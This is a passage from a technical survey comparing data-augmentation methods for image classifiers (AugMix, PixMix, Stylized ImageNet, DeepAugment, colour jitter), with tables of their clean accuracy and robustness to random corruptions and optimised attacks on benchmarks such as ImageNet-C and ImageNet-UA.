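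Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that changing an image's colours can make its label wrong. In their example, exchanging colour histograms gives a bird the colours of a different class, but the training label stays the same. A wide hue range in colour jitter carries the same risk for classes that differ mainly in colour, such as lemons and limes.

### The consistency loss in AugMix

Unlike in ordinary augmentation, the label in AugMix applies only to the original picture, and a second term in the loss pushes the model to give the altered versions the same answer as the original. The program makes two AugMix versions of every picture. Write p₀ for the probabilities that the model gives to the classes on the original, and p₁ and p₂ for those on the two versions. The loss is

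$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

where λ sets the weight of the second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each of the three predictions with their average M:

$$M=\tfrac13(p_0+p_1+p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/M) over the classes. It is zero when a prediction equals the average and grows as the prediction differs more from it.

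Suppose there are two classes, truck and ship, and the model gives truck a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on the first version and 0.4 on the second. The average is 0.7, the three divergences are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and JS is 0.111. If the second version had also received 0.8, JS would be only 0.009. The term is therefore largest for pictures where an alteration greatly changes the model's prediction. If the model confidently calls all three versions of a truck a ship, the term is close to zero, and only the ordinary loss on the original corrects the mistake.

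Hendrycks and colleagues found that two altered versions work better than one and that a third adds little. Using two takes more computation, because the model has to process three pictures instead of one.

The consistency term trains the model to give the same answer on different versions of a picture. The two versions are random draws, so the loss measures an average over the perturbation set, like other augmentation, rather than the worst case an attacker would look for. The term also covers only changes that the operations can produce. The list has no hue shift, so training does little to teach the model to give a red truck and a teal one the same label.

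### PixMix: blending in fractals

*PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training pictures with images that belong to no class. Of these images, 14,230 are fractals, computer-generated patterns that repeat at different scales, taken from curated collections on the art site DeviantArt. Another 4,700 are feature visualisations, which are pictures made to excite one unit inside a neural network as strongly as possible. These came from the early layers of several convolutional networks and tend to show dense, colourful patterns. The blended picture keeps the training picture's label because neither source contains a competing object.

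The program works in rounds:

1. Start with either the original picture or a copy altered by one operation, such as rotation, solarising or posterising, with equal chances.
2. Draw the number of rounds at random from 0 to k, where k is 4 by default.
3. In each round, choose a partner, which is either a freshly altered copy of the original or a picture from the collection.
4. Blend the current picture with its partner by addition or by multiplication, again at random.

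With z for the partner, the two ways of blending are roughly

$$x\leftarrow a\,x+b\,z\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\leftarrow x^{a}z^{b}$$

The PixMix program draws the weights a and b separately from Beta distributions, so they need not add up to 1, and a mixed pixel can be brighter or darker than both of its sources. AugMix's weights always add up to 1, so every mixed value stays within the range of the copies.

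On a scale from 0 to 1, the truck pixel is about (0.82, 0.24, 0.24). Suppose it is mixed with a blue part of a fractal, (0.2, 0.4, 0.9), with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Without any rescaling, addition gives (0.80, 0.34, 0.49), a pinkish red. Multiplication gives (0.52, 0.21, 0.27), a darker red, because a channel stays bright only if it is fairly bright in both pictures. Addition shifts the hue by about 20 degrees and multiplication by about 11. The next pixel on the same truck may be mixed with an orange part of the fractal and shift the other way.

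Unlike colour jitter, PixMix doesn't apply one colour rule to the whole picture, so the colour changes vary from place to place. The fractal also adds edges and fine patterns that the object doesn't have. PixMix therefore trains a model on local changes of colour and texture, but it doesn't recolour the whole truck evenly.

PixMix changes many training pictures less than the examples suggest. According to the published pseudocode, 10% of pictures are left unchanged. About 39% are never blended with a fractal or feature visualisation, because the program either does no mixing rounds or mixes in an altered copy of the same picture in every round. PixMix averages about two augmentations per picture, whereas AugMix may use up to nine operations.

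Hendrycks and colleagues also tried other image collections in place of their own. With FractalDB, a set of black-and-white fractals, the model had an error rate of 33.9% on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. With the colour fractals alone, the error rate was 32.3%. The colour set was hand-picked for visual interest, so even this small gap may not be due to colour.

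PixMix differs from adversarial training, even though its feature visualisations are made by gradient search. The searches find images that excite units in other, fixed networks, and they don't use the training picture's label or the mistakes of the model in training. In one variant, Hendrycks and colleagues computed new visualisations for the current model as it learned, which made training substantially slower. Even in that variant, the search still maximised a unit's activation rather than the model's error.

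The PixMix paper compares PixMix with a reduced version of AugMix, trained without its consistency loss because that loss needs at least three times the memory. In the original AugMix experiments, leaving out the loss raised the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 11.2% to 13.1%.

### Stylized ImageNet and DeepAugment

AugMix and PixMix leave much of an object's own texture visible. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to replace it by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. They used a method called AdaIN. One network turns the photograph and the painting into stacks of feature maps, which record where simple patterns occur. AdaIN shifts and scales each of the photograph's maps until its mean and spread match the painting's, and another network turns the result back into a picture.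 Natural Color Fool makes a similar adjustment to three colour channels, but AdaIN's features also carry texture, so it transfers brushstrokes as well as colours. They ran AdaIN at full strength, and most large shapes survived. To check that the old texture was gone, they trained and tested a network that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The right label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures but only 10.0% of stylised ones. The new colours can be far from natural, but each picture is stylised only once, so a given truck has the same palette throughout training.

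DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through damaged neural networks. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used two networks that normally return a picture much like their input, one built for image compression (CAE) and one for sharpening low-resolution pictures (EDSR). Their program sets some of a network's weights to zero, reverses their signs or flips their arrangement, and also disturbs the signals between layers. It picks new weight changes for about one picture in twenty and new signal disturbances for every picture. Each network produces one distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the originals. A variant called Noise2Net uses small random networks instead of trained ones. It adds their output to the picture in four stages, with a strength between 0.375 and 0.75, and draws new weights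 for every batch. Both methods change colours only as a side effect, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how far hues move.

### Colour and texture changes by method

Only colour jitter deliberately varies the hue of a whole picture, and it covers the full colour wheel only if the user sets it to. With that setting, it draws from nearly the same set of colour changes as Hosseini and Poovendran's attack. The other methods expose a model to more varied textures, but their hue changes depend on which operation, fractal, painting or damaged network the program picks.

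| Method | Hue | Saturation, brightness and contrast | Texture | One colour rule for the whole picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | Direct, within the chosen range; some versions omit it | Direct, within the chosen ranges | Almost unchanged | Yes |
| AugMix, original list | Indirect, through solarising, posterising, autocontrast and equalising; usually diluted | Indirect, through the same operations | Overlapping copies and flattened shading | No, if a chain moves the picture |
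| AugMix, longer list | Indirect, as above | Direct, but diluted | As above, plus changes in sharpness | No, if a chain moves the picture |
| PixMix | Borrowed from fractals and feature visualisations | Changed by the blending, sometimes strongly | Adds foreign patterns on top of the object's own | No |
| Stylized ImageNet | Borrowed from one painting per picture | Borrowed from the same painting | Mostly replaced | No |
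| DeepAugment | Accidental | Accidental | Distorted in many ways | No |

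## How much do these augmentations gain on random corruptions, and what do they cost in clean accuracy?

ImageNet-C barely tests hue, so an augmentation can do well on it without changing colours much. On ResNet-50, PixMix lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) from 78.2 to 65.8. Most methods also keep clean accuracy within about 1.5 points of the baseline. The exceptions involve style augmentation, small networks or very small images, where the loss can exceed 15 points.

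### Gains on ImageNet-C

In their 2021 PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and trained it with PixMix for another 90 epochs (passes through the training pictures). Their baseline used only random crops and mirror images. Of the other methods in the comparison, Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another, and EDSR is one of the two networks DeepAugment uses. The last column shows results on ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark with ten further corruptions.

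| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | 78.2 | 39.0% |
| CutMix | 77.1% | 77.8 | 40.2% |
| Cutout | 77.4% | 76.9 | 39.8% |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 73.8 | 42.0% |
| Mixup | 77.3% | 72.7 | 45.0% |
| Noise2Net | 77.3% | 71.6 | 42.3% |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 77.2% | 71.0 | 43.5% |
| Stylized and ordinary ImageNet | 74.6% | 70.9 | 42.4% |
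| PixMix | 77.4% | 65.8 | 55.7% |
| EDSR | 76.5% | 65.4 | 45.3% |

PixMix cut the clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%, which is far too little to explain its gain on corrupted pictures. The baseline's accuracy is 37.1 points lower on ImageNet-C̄ than on clean pictures, while the PixMix model's is only 21.7 points lower. Cutout cut the clean error just as much, but the Cutout model's accuracy is 37.6 points lower on ImageNet-C̄, so it is no more robust to the corruptions themselves than the baseline.

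The three noise corruptions make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 44% of PixMix's improvement in mCE. Brightness and contrast are the corruptions closest to recolouring. On a scale where AlexNet scores 100, PixMix cut contrast error from 75 to 53, but brightness error only from 62 to 56. AutoAugment, which may change brightness during training, did slightly better on brightness, at 55. The model trained partly on stylised pictures scored 62 on brightness, the same as the baseline, even though style augmentation replaces colours more thoroughly than any other method in the table.

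A method seems to gain most on corruptions that resemble its training pictures. On ImageNet-C̄, PixMix lowered the error from 86% to 48% for pictures overlaid with concentric waves, and from 77% to 48% for a cloudy pattern called plasma noise. Both corruptions overlay dense patterns on the picture, as PixMix does in training. For bright sparkles, the error fell only from 38% to 33%. Hendrycks and colleagues list EDSR and Noise2Net separately from the other augmentations because noise-based methods can nearly overlap with the noise in ImageNet-C. EDSR's results are consistent with that concern, since it matches PixMix on ImageNet-C but does ten points worse on ImageNet-C̄.

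The gains are larger on small pictures. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the baseline mislabelled 26.4% of corrupted pictures, AugMix 12.4% and PixMix 9.5%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 50.0%, 35.4% and 30.5%. Cutout lowered the clean error on CIFAR-100 from 21.3% to 19.9% but raised the corrupted error from 50.0% to 51.5%. Better clean accuracy therefore does not guarantee better average-case robustness, even to random corruptions.

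### Whether the ranking held in later comparisons

The AugMix row in the table understates the method because it shows the reduced version, without the consistency loss. In *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing vision models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the official ResNet-50 versions of several methods with versions they retrained, adjusting the training settings to match each official recipe.

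| Training | Official: clean accuracy | Official: mCE | Retrained: clean accuracy | Retrained: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 76.9% | 57.5 | 76.6% | 57.6 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 60.4 | 76.6% | 60.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 65.3 | 77.8% | 64.1 |
| Stylized and ordinary ImageNet | 74.6% | 69.3 | 75.5% | 67.7 |

PRIME, another augmentation method, had the lowest mCE of all the ResNet-50 models in the comparison, which didn't include PixMix. The official AugMix reached an mCE of 65.3, which eliminates PixMix's five-point lead over the reduced version of AugMix.

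Comparing mCE across papers is a little risky. The PixMix paper reports an mCE of 70.9 for the stylised model, while Mao and colleagues report 69.3 for the official one at the same clean accuracy. The plain ResNet-50 differs by about as much, with 78.2 in the PixMix paper and 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original benchmark. If the PixMix paper's scores are all about 1.5 points too high relative to the other papers, PixMix would score roughly 64.3 on their scale, between the official AugMix and the retrained one. The safest reading is that PixMix and full AugMix are about level on ImageNet-C, with DeepAugment ahead of both.

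Mao and colleagues also tested their models on stylised pictures. The retrained model with stylised pictures in its training set labelled 59.4% of them correctly. Apart from the official version of the same method, no other ResNet-50 in the comparison exceeded 17.4%. Yet the two versions have the highest mCEs in the table above. Training on one family of random colour and texture changes helped much more on that family than elsewhere, where the gain was modest.

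*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compared five augmentations on four datasets, using the same network for every augmentation within a dataset, and found that the ranking changed with the dataset. The networks were a Wide ResNet for CIFAR and the smaller ResNet-18 for ImageNet. RandAugment applies a few random operations at a shared strength, and StyleAug is a form of style augmentation. The "corrupted" columns give accuracy averaged over the corruptions, without dividing by AlexNet's errors.

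| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.3% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 30.6% |
| AugMix | 95.6% | 84.8% | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% | 33.1% |
| PixMix | 95.8% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 38.5% |
| DeepAugment | 80.9% | 68.1% | 65.1% | 43.3% |
| StyleAug | 90.6% | 69.5% | 54.4% | 24.5% |

DeepAugment came last on corrupted CIFAR-10 and first on corrupted ImageNet. AugMix more than halved the error gap to PixMix on CIFAR-10 and gained almost nothing on ImageNet, in sharp contrast to its results on ResNet-50. PixMix did better than AugMix on the corrupted version of every dataset, including CIFAR-100 and tinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But Yoo and Yoon trained each ImageNet model only once and for only 50 epochs, whereas Mao and colleagues gave AugMix 180. (Yoo and Yoon also print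 the same corrupted error for PixMix, 61.51%, on ImageNet and tinyImageNet, which could be a coincidence or a copying slip.)

Measures that count only the errors a corruption adds can make a model look more robust than one that gets more corrupted pictures right. On ImageNet, StyleAug's accuracy falls by 29.9 points from clean to corrupted pictures, while the baseline's falls by 38.9. StyleAug still gets fewer corrupted pictures right, because its clean accuracy is so much lower.

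Yoo and Yoon attribute the differences to how many augmented pictures stay close to their originals. In their theory, such pictures steer training towards a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and models at flat minima generalise better to altered pictures. DeepAugment fits this theory in one respect, since it leaves almost no pictures close to the original on CIFAR-100 but about as many as AugMix on ImageNet.

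The order of the methods fits less well. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix pictures lie within a distance of 0.5 from the original, compared with only 0.1% of PixMix pictures, but PixMix has the lower error on corrupted pictures, 35.1% against 42.6%. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce nearly equal shares of close pictures, but only DeepAugment improves accuracy on corruptions. A simpler explanation for DeepAugment's poor CIFAR results is that the damaged networks it uses to alter pictures ruin those of only 32 × 32 pixels. DeepAugment also lowered clean accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100.

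### The cost on ordinary pictures

Most of these augmentations slightly raise the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. The original model had a clean accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 76.8% for DeepAugment, 77.4% for PixMix and 77.6% for AugMix. A model trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix scored slightly lower than the original, at 75.9%.

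Some of the gain probably comes from longer training. PixMix reached 77.4% after 90 epochs and 78.2% after 180, and the AugMix model was also trained for 180. Retraining alone can also change accuracy. Mao and colleagues' AugMix model was 0.3 points more accurate than the official one, and their stylised model was 0.9 points more accurate. A difference of half a point between two augmentations therefore means little unless the same people trained both models with the same recipe.

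Style augmentation lowers clean accuracy more, and the size of the drop depends on how many ordinary pictures remain in training. Krumpl and colleagues list a model trained only on Stylized ImageNet with a clean accuracy of 60.2%, about 16 points below the original model. The official model trained on stylised and ordinary pictures together reaches 74.6%. A version trained further on ordinary pictures reaches 76.7%, which recovers the whole loss. The extra training may also bring back some of the reliance on texture that the stylised pictures were meant to remove, which clean accuracy doesn't measure.

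Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy far more than most augmentation does. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, training against L-infinity changes of up to 8 out of 255 reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5%.

The ResNet-18 results are less reassuring than those for ResNet-50, because all five augmentations that Yoo and Yoon tested lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. The loss was smallest for AugMix (0.15 points) and largest for StyleAug (15.1), with PixMix at 2.6 and DeepAugment at 4.4. PixMix and DeepAugment also improved average-case robustness considerably, while StyleAug lowered accuracy on corrupted images too. Across their datasets, Yoo and Yoon found only a weak link between clean accuracy and robustness.

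In their CIFAR-10 results, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix each add more than five points of clean accuracy, probably mostly because the baseline was weak. Its clean accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.6% for the baseline Wide ResNet in the PixMix experiments, where PixMix added only 0.2 points.

The pictures that PixMix blends in also affect the balance between clean and corrupted error. On CIFAR-100, the usual collection of fractals and feature visualisations gave a clean error of 20.3% and a corrupted error of 30.5%. When Hendrycks and colleagues used 300,000 ordinary photographs instead, the clean error improved to 19.6% but the corrupted error worsened to 34.5%. Feature visualisations alone gave 21.5% and 30.3%, which is 1.2 points worse than the usual collection on clean pictures and 0.2 points better on corrupted ones. Changing the number of mixing rounds and the distribution of blending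 weights had little effect within the range they tried, with clean error staying between 19.7% and 20.3%.

### How strength changes the cost

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) studied the effect of strength more directly. For each training picture, the method picks N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them at the same strength M. The list includes changes to saturation, contrast and brightness as well as rotations and shifts, but no change of hue. On ImageNet, RandAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%, which equals AutoAugment's result without its compute-intensive search. It raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network, from 84.0% to 85.0%.

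Cubuk and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 at augmentation strengths from 0 to 30, with 20 runs for each result. Wider networks did best with stronger distortions. When the researchers varied the number of training pictures, small sets gained more from augmentation than large ones (3.0 points against 1.5 in their example), but larger sets did best with stronger augmentation. They had expected small sets to need stronger augmentation, and suggest that heavy distortion may leave too little usable signal when there are few pictures.

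This may help to explain the losses on ResNet-18, which is a small network for a dataset as large as ImageNet. On tinyImageNet, the same network gained 5.4 points of clean accuracy from RandAugment. The pattern also limits what we can conclude from a published gain of one point. Cubuk and colleagues chose N and M for CIFAR by checking accuracy on held-out pictures, so the published results come from settings that suit clean accuracy. An engineer who widens a colour range to cover an attacker's options isn't choosing it for clean accuracy and may lose more of it.

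These comparisons include no separate figure for colour jitter. Mao and colleagues use it when they train vision transformers, a newer type of network, but they combine it with other augmentations, including CutMix and Mixup. The combined gain doesn't show how rotating hue all the way round the colour wheel affects clean accuracy.

### Classes that depend on colour

Overall accuracy can barely change even when a few classes get much worse. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 50 validation pictures each. Suppose training with a wide hue range makes a model confuse lemons with oranges and causes similar confusion in 18 other classes, so that accuracy drops by 30 points in each of these 20 classes. Those losses lower overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. If the other 980 classes gain 0.7 points each, overall accuracy rises slightly and the augmentation appears harmless.

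Whether colour changes are harmless depends on the task. Recolouring a photograph of a house number doesn't change its digits, so the labels stay correct. On SVHN, a dataset of such photographs, Cubuk and colleagues raised a small Wide ResNet's accuracy from 96.7% to 98.3% when training on the core set of 73,000 pictures, although their operations also moved and rotated the digits.

Changing hues is riskier for flowers and birds, because some species differ only in colour. Suppose 40 of the 100 species in a flower dataset have a near twin in another colour, and accuracy on each of those 40 falls by 30 points. Overall accuracy then falls by 12 points, and training longer won't fix this if recolouring has made the labels wrong. Before widening the hue range for such a task, an engineer should compare accuracy class by class and check whether people can still name the recoloured flowers.

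## Do the gains survive when the distortions are optimised?

Most of the gains do not survive optimisation. AugMix raises a ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.2% to 59.1% on eight randomly generated distortions. When an attacker optimises the same eight distortions, accuracy is 3.5% with AugMix and 1.6% without it.

These figures come from ImageNet-UA, the benchmark of optimised attacks by Kaufmann and colleagues, which has two versions with different attacks. The early version, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, used six attacks and a score called mUAR, on which AugMix looked much better. The 2023 version uses eight attacks and a score called UA2.

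### The eight attacks behind UA2

The program starts from random settings, such as a brightness for every snowflake, and optimises them with 80 to 100 steps of PGD. With no steps, the result is a random distortion of the same kind. The table gives the accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 under random and optimised distortions. The "random" column comes from a sample of 1,000 pictures, on which the model's clean accuracy was 75.2%.

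| Attack | What the search adjusts | Steps | Medium limit | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | How far each part of the picture shifts | 100 | 0.25 | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Gabor | Patches of striped noise | 100 | 0.04 | 47.7% | 0.9% |
| Glitch | Shifts of the colour channels in horizontal bars | 90 | 0.05 | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| JPEG | The numbers that encode the compressed picture | 80 | 3/255 | 74.3% | 0.0% |
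| Kaleidoscope | The colours and edges of overlaid polygons | 90 | 0.1 | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | How coarse each block of the picture becomes | 100 | 5 | 74.1% | 0.3% |
| Snow | The brightness of each snowflake | 100 | 15 | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| Wood | Rings like those in a plank, laid over the picture | 80 | 0.05 | 55.7% | 6.3% |

Each attack's limit applies to that attack's own settings, so Snow's 15 and Wood's 0.05 are on unrelated scales. Each attack also has a low and a high limit (10 and 25 for Snow), but the published scores use the medium limit unless otherwise noted.

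Random snow barely lowers the model's accuracy, while optimised snow reduces it to 0.1%. Kaleidoscope is the exception because even its random polygons reduce accuracy to 6.3%. People still label 93.0% of the optimised Kaleidoscope pictures correctly.

UA2 is the plain average of the eight accuracies under attack:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here ε_A is the limit for attack A. The rules forbid training on any of the eight attacks, so a model is tested on distortions its developers did not prepare for.

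### The ranking reverses after optimisation

Kaufmann and colleagues compared six ResNet-50 models on random distortions, on ImageNet-C and on optimised distortions. The last column below is the optimised score divided by the random one.

| Training | Random versions of the eight attacks | mCE (lower is better) | UA2 | Share of accuracy that survives optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.2% | 76.7 | 1.6% | 3% |
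| AugMix | 59.1% | 65.7 | 3.5% | 6% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 61.1 | 3.0% | 5% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 69.2 | 4.8% | 8% |
| Adversarial, L2 (size 5) | 43.2% | 89.0 | 13.9% | 32% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity (8/255) | 40.6% | 85.1 | 10.0% | 25% |

The two adversarially trained models have the highest UA2 but rank last in the first two columns of results. DeepAugment has the best random score and the best mCE, but the lowest UA2 of the three augmentations. Choosing a model by mCE would therefore mean choosing DeepAugment, whose UA2 is less than a quarter of that of L2 adversarial training.

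All three augmentations still beat plain training in every column, though the gains become very small. AugMix more than doubles UA2, but its model still fails on 96.5% of the attacked pictures.

Part of the reversal comes from the L2 model's lower accuracy on undistorted pictures, which is 56.1% compared with 76.1% for the plain model. Random distortions lower its accuracy by 12.9 points and the plain model's by 20.9. Adversarial training therefore helps against random distortions, but not enough to make up for the accuracy lost on undistorted pictures.

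The caption of the original table describes mCE as a guide to the optimised score, but the main text describes it as a guide to the unoptimised score, which the numbers support. The proposed explanation is that optimisation turns UA2 into a worst-case measure, which behaves more like accuracy under an Lp attack than like performance on ImageNet-C.

The small differences between augmentations deserve little weight. When the attacks were repeated with new random starts, the plain model's UA2 had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points, but this doesn't include variation between training runs. The plain ResNet-50 also has a UA2 of 1.6% in three published tables and 1.0% in a fourth, with no explanation. This difference is larger than the half-point gap between AugMix and DeepAugment.

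### CutMix does better than AugMix

In the table with the lower baseline, MoEx and CutMix both score 6.0%. MoEx swaps statistics of the network's internal features between two training pictures and blends their labels. A model trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix scores 1.8% in the same table, lower than either method alone in the main comparison.

In the PixMix experiments, CutMix hardly lowered mCE, while AugMix lowered it by about seven points. ImageNet-UA used different training runs, but the contrast is large enough to strengthen the case against using mCE to predict accuracy under attack.

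CutMix also compares well with mild adversarial training. L2 training at size 1 gives a UA2 of 6.4%, but its clean accuracy is 69.1%, compared with 78.6% for CutMix. Stronger adversarial training, at size 3, gives a much higher UA2 of 12.2% but lowers clean accuracy to 62.8%.

Most of the CutMix gain comes from two attacks. Accuracy rises from 4.4% to 17.9% under Elastic and from 6.3% to 15.5% under Wood, but stays at 0.2% or less under JPEG and Kaleidoscope.

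Mixup, CutMix and MoEx have the three highest scores among the augmentations, and all three blend labels as well as images. Training on blended labels tends to make a model less confident, which also changes the gradients that the attacker follows. Some of the gain could therefore come from making the attacker's search less effective. A stronger attack would settle this, but Kaufmann and colleagues report one only for DINOv2 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

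Newer networks score much higher without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network, reaches 19.2%, and DINOv2 reaches 27.7%, about twice the score of the L2-trained ResNet-50. These models differ from a plain ResNet-50 in size, design, training data and pretraining as well as augmentation, so their scores don't isolate the effect of augmentation. DINOv2's score may be too high, because UA2 relies on PGD, which greatly overestimated DINOv2's accuracy against L-infinity changes.

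### The more encouraging early results

In the early version, Kang and colleagues were more hopeful about augmentation. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Adding stylised pictures to the training set raised it to 14.6, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to small patches of the training pictures, raised it to 16.2. Pretraining a much larger network on about a billion images produced a smaller gain than AugMix, from 13.4 to 19.0. None of these methods reduced clean accuracy much, and they called defences without adversarial training a promising avenue.

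mUAR takes more work to compute than UA2. For each attack, the researchers chose six distortion sizes, ε₁ to ε₆. They then trained models adversarially against that very attack and recorded the best accuracy at each size, called the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). A model's score against one attack is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

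A score of 100 means the model does as well against an attack as models trained specifically against it. mUAR is the average score over six attacks: L1 (which limits the sum of all pixel changes), Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

A UAR of 24.7 therefore doesn't mean that the model labels 24.7% of the pictures correctly. The last two columns show accuracy averaged over the six sizes, calculated by multiplying each UAR by the average ATA for that attack.

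| Attack | Plain, UAR | Stylised, UAR | AugMix, UAR | Plain, accuracy | AugMix, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 34.3 | 13.6% | 23.1% |
| Elastic | 24.9 | 26.0 | 38.8 | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| JPEG | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Fog | 15.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.8% | 21.4% |
| Snow | 11.9 | 12.5 | 24.7 | 8.1% | 16.8% |
| Gabor | 4.9 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Mean | 13.2 | 14.6 | 23.2 | 9.0% | 15.9% |

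### Why the two versions look so different

Converting mUAR to accuracy accounts for part of the difference. AugMix's ten-point gain in mUAR is about seven points in accuracy, which is still far more than the 1.9 points it gains in UA2.

The range of distortion sizes probably explains much of the rest. The researchers set the smallest size so that an adversarially trained model would do almost as well under attack as an ordinary model does on clean pictures. The largest size had to push accuracy below 25% or confuse people. mUAR averages over the whole range, so a model that resists only the mildest attacks still earns points. Under Snow, AugMix's accuracies at the six sizes add up to about 101 percentage points. It could reach that total by labelling 70% of the pictures correctly at the smallest size, 31% at the next and none at the other four. UA2 uses a single medium size, so a model with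 those accuracies could score close to zero on it.

The task was also easier for the model in the early version. The researchers used only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and restricted the model's choices to those, which raised the plain ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 94.2%. The attacker also had to push each picture towards one randomly chosen wrong class. In the 2023 version, the search works against the correct label, so the attack succeeds if the model chooses any of the 999 wrong classes.

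The number of steps can't explain the better scores, because the early attacks ran for 200 steps, at least twice as many as the 2023 attacks. Cutting the early attacks to 50 steps changed the main results only slightly.

Most of AugMix's gain in the early version doesn't depend on including L1 and Fog. On the four attacks that appear in both versions (Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor, though not with identical code), AugMix raises average accuracy in the early version from 7.2% to 12.7%.

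AugMix multiplies the plain model's score by a similar factor in both versions, about 1.8 in the early one and 2.2 in the 2023 one. L2 adversarial training does far better in both, with an mUAR of 50.7. AugMix closes about 27% of the gap between plain and L2 training on mUAR, and about 15% on UA2.

Even very mild adversarial training beat AugMix in the early version. Training against L2 changes of size 150, on the 0 to 255 scale, gave an mUAR of 27.1 and a clean accuracy of 86.6%, compared with 86.7% for ordinary training. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, a change of that size moves each colour value by about 0.4 levels. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues trained these models on only the 100 classes, while the AugMix model was trained on all 1,000. However, the two ordinarily trained models have similar mUARs, at 14.0 and 13.2.

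### Why the JPEG result matters

Augmentation did not change the JPEG score. The plain ResNet-50 and all three augmented versions had a UAR of 1.8, which means that each model's accuracies over the six distortion sizes added up to between six and seven percentage points. Their accuracy at the smallest size was therefore below 7%, while models trained adversarially against JPEG reached 85.0% at that size.

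The 2023 figures show the same pattern. L2 adversarial training raises accuracy under the JPEG attack from 0.0% to 39.7%, the largest gain on any of the eight attacks, while CutMix reaches 0.2%.

The attack applies a separate small change to each of the many numbers that encode the compressed picture. It is probably the distortion in the benchmark most similar to an Lp attack. The other attacks mostly move, cover or coarsen recognisable parts of the picture, which is closer to what augmentation does.

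### PixMix on CIFAR-10

The 2023 tables give a UA2 for PixMix only on CIFAR-10, where the attacks use similar ideas but run for 20 to 80 steps. PixMix scores 15.0%, compared with 7.4% for a standard model. Their clean accuracies are 95.1% and 95.8% respectively.

The PixMix model is a Wide ResNet-40-2, while the standard one appears to be a Wide ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide. Bigger networks did better on UA2 in a separate test with ConvNeXt-V2 models, so the difference in size may hide some of PixMix's gain. A fair estimate would require training the same network both ways.

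PixMix does much worse than adversarial training. Training against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 gives a UA2 of 37.3% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%. Doubling the limit to 8/255 raises UA2 to 41.4% but lowers clean accuracy to 84.3%. Combining adversarial training with PixMix does better than either method alone.

### Lp attacks on augmented models

Lp attacks are a second test, and they use a distortion that none of the augmentations imitates. In the 2021 PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD and let each colour value change by at most 2 out of 255, a quarter of the usual limit. The corrupted pictures in the table are CIFAR-10 images with random corruptions.

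| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.6% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Cutout | 74.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| CutMix | 73.5% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| AutoAugment | 77.8% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Mixup | 79.0% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 87.6% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% | 7.1% |

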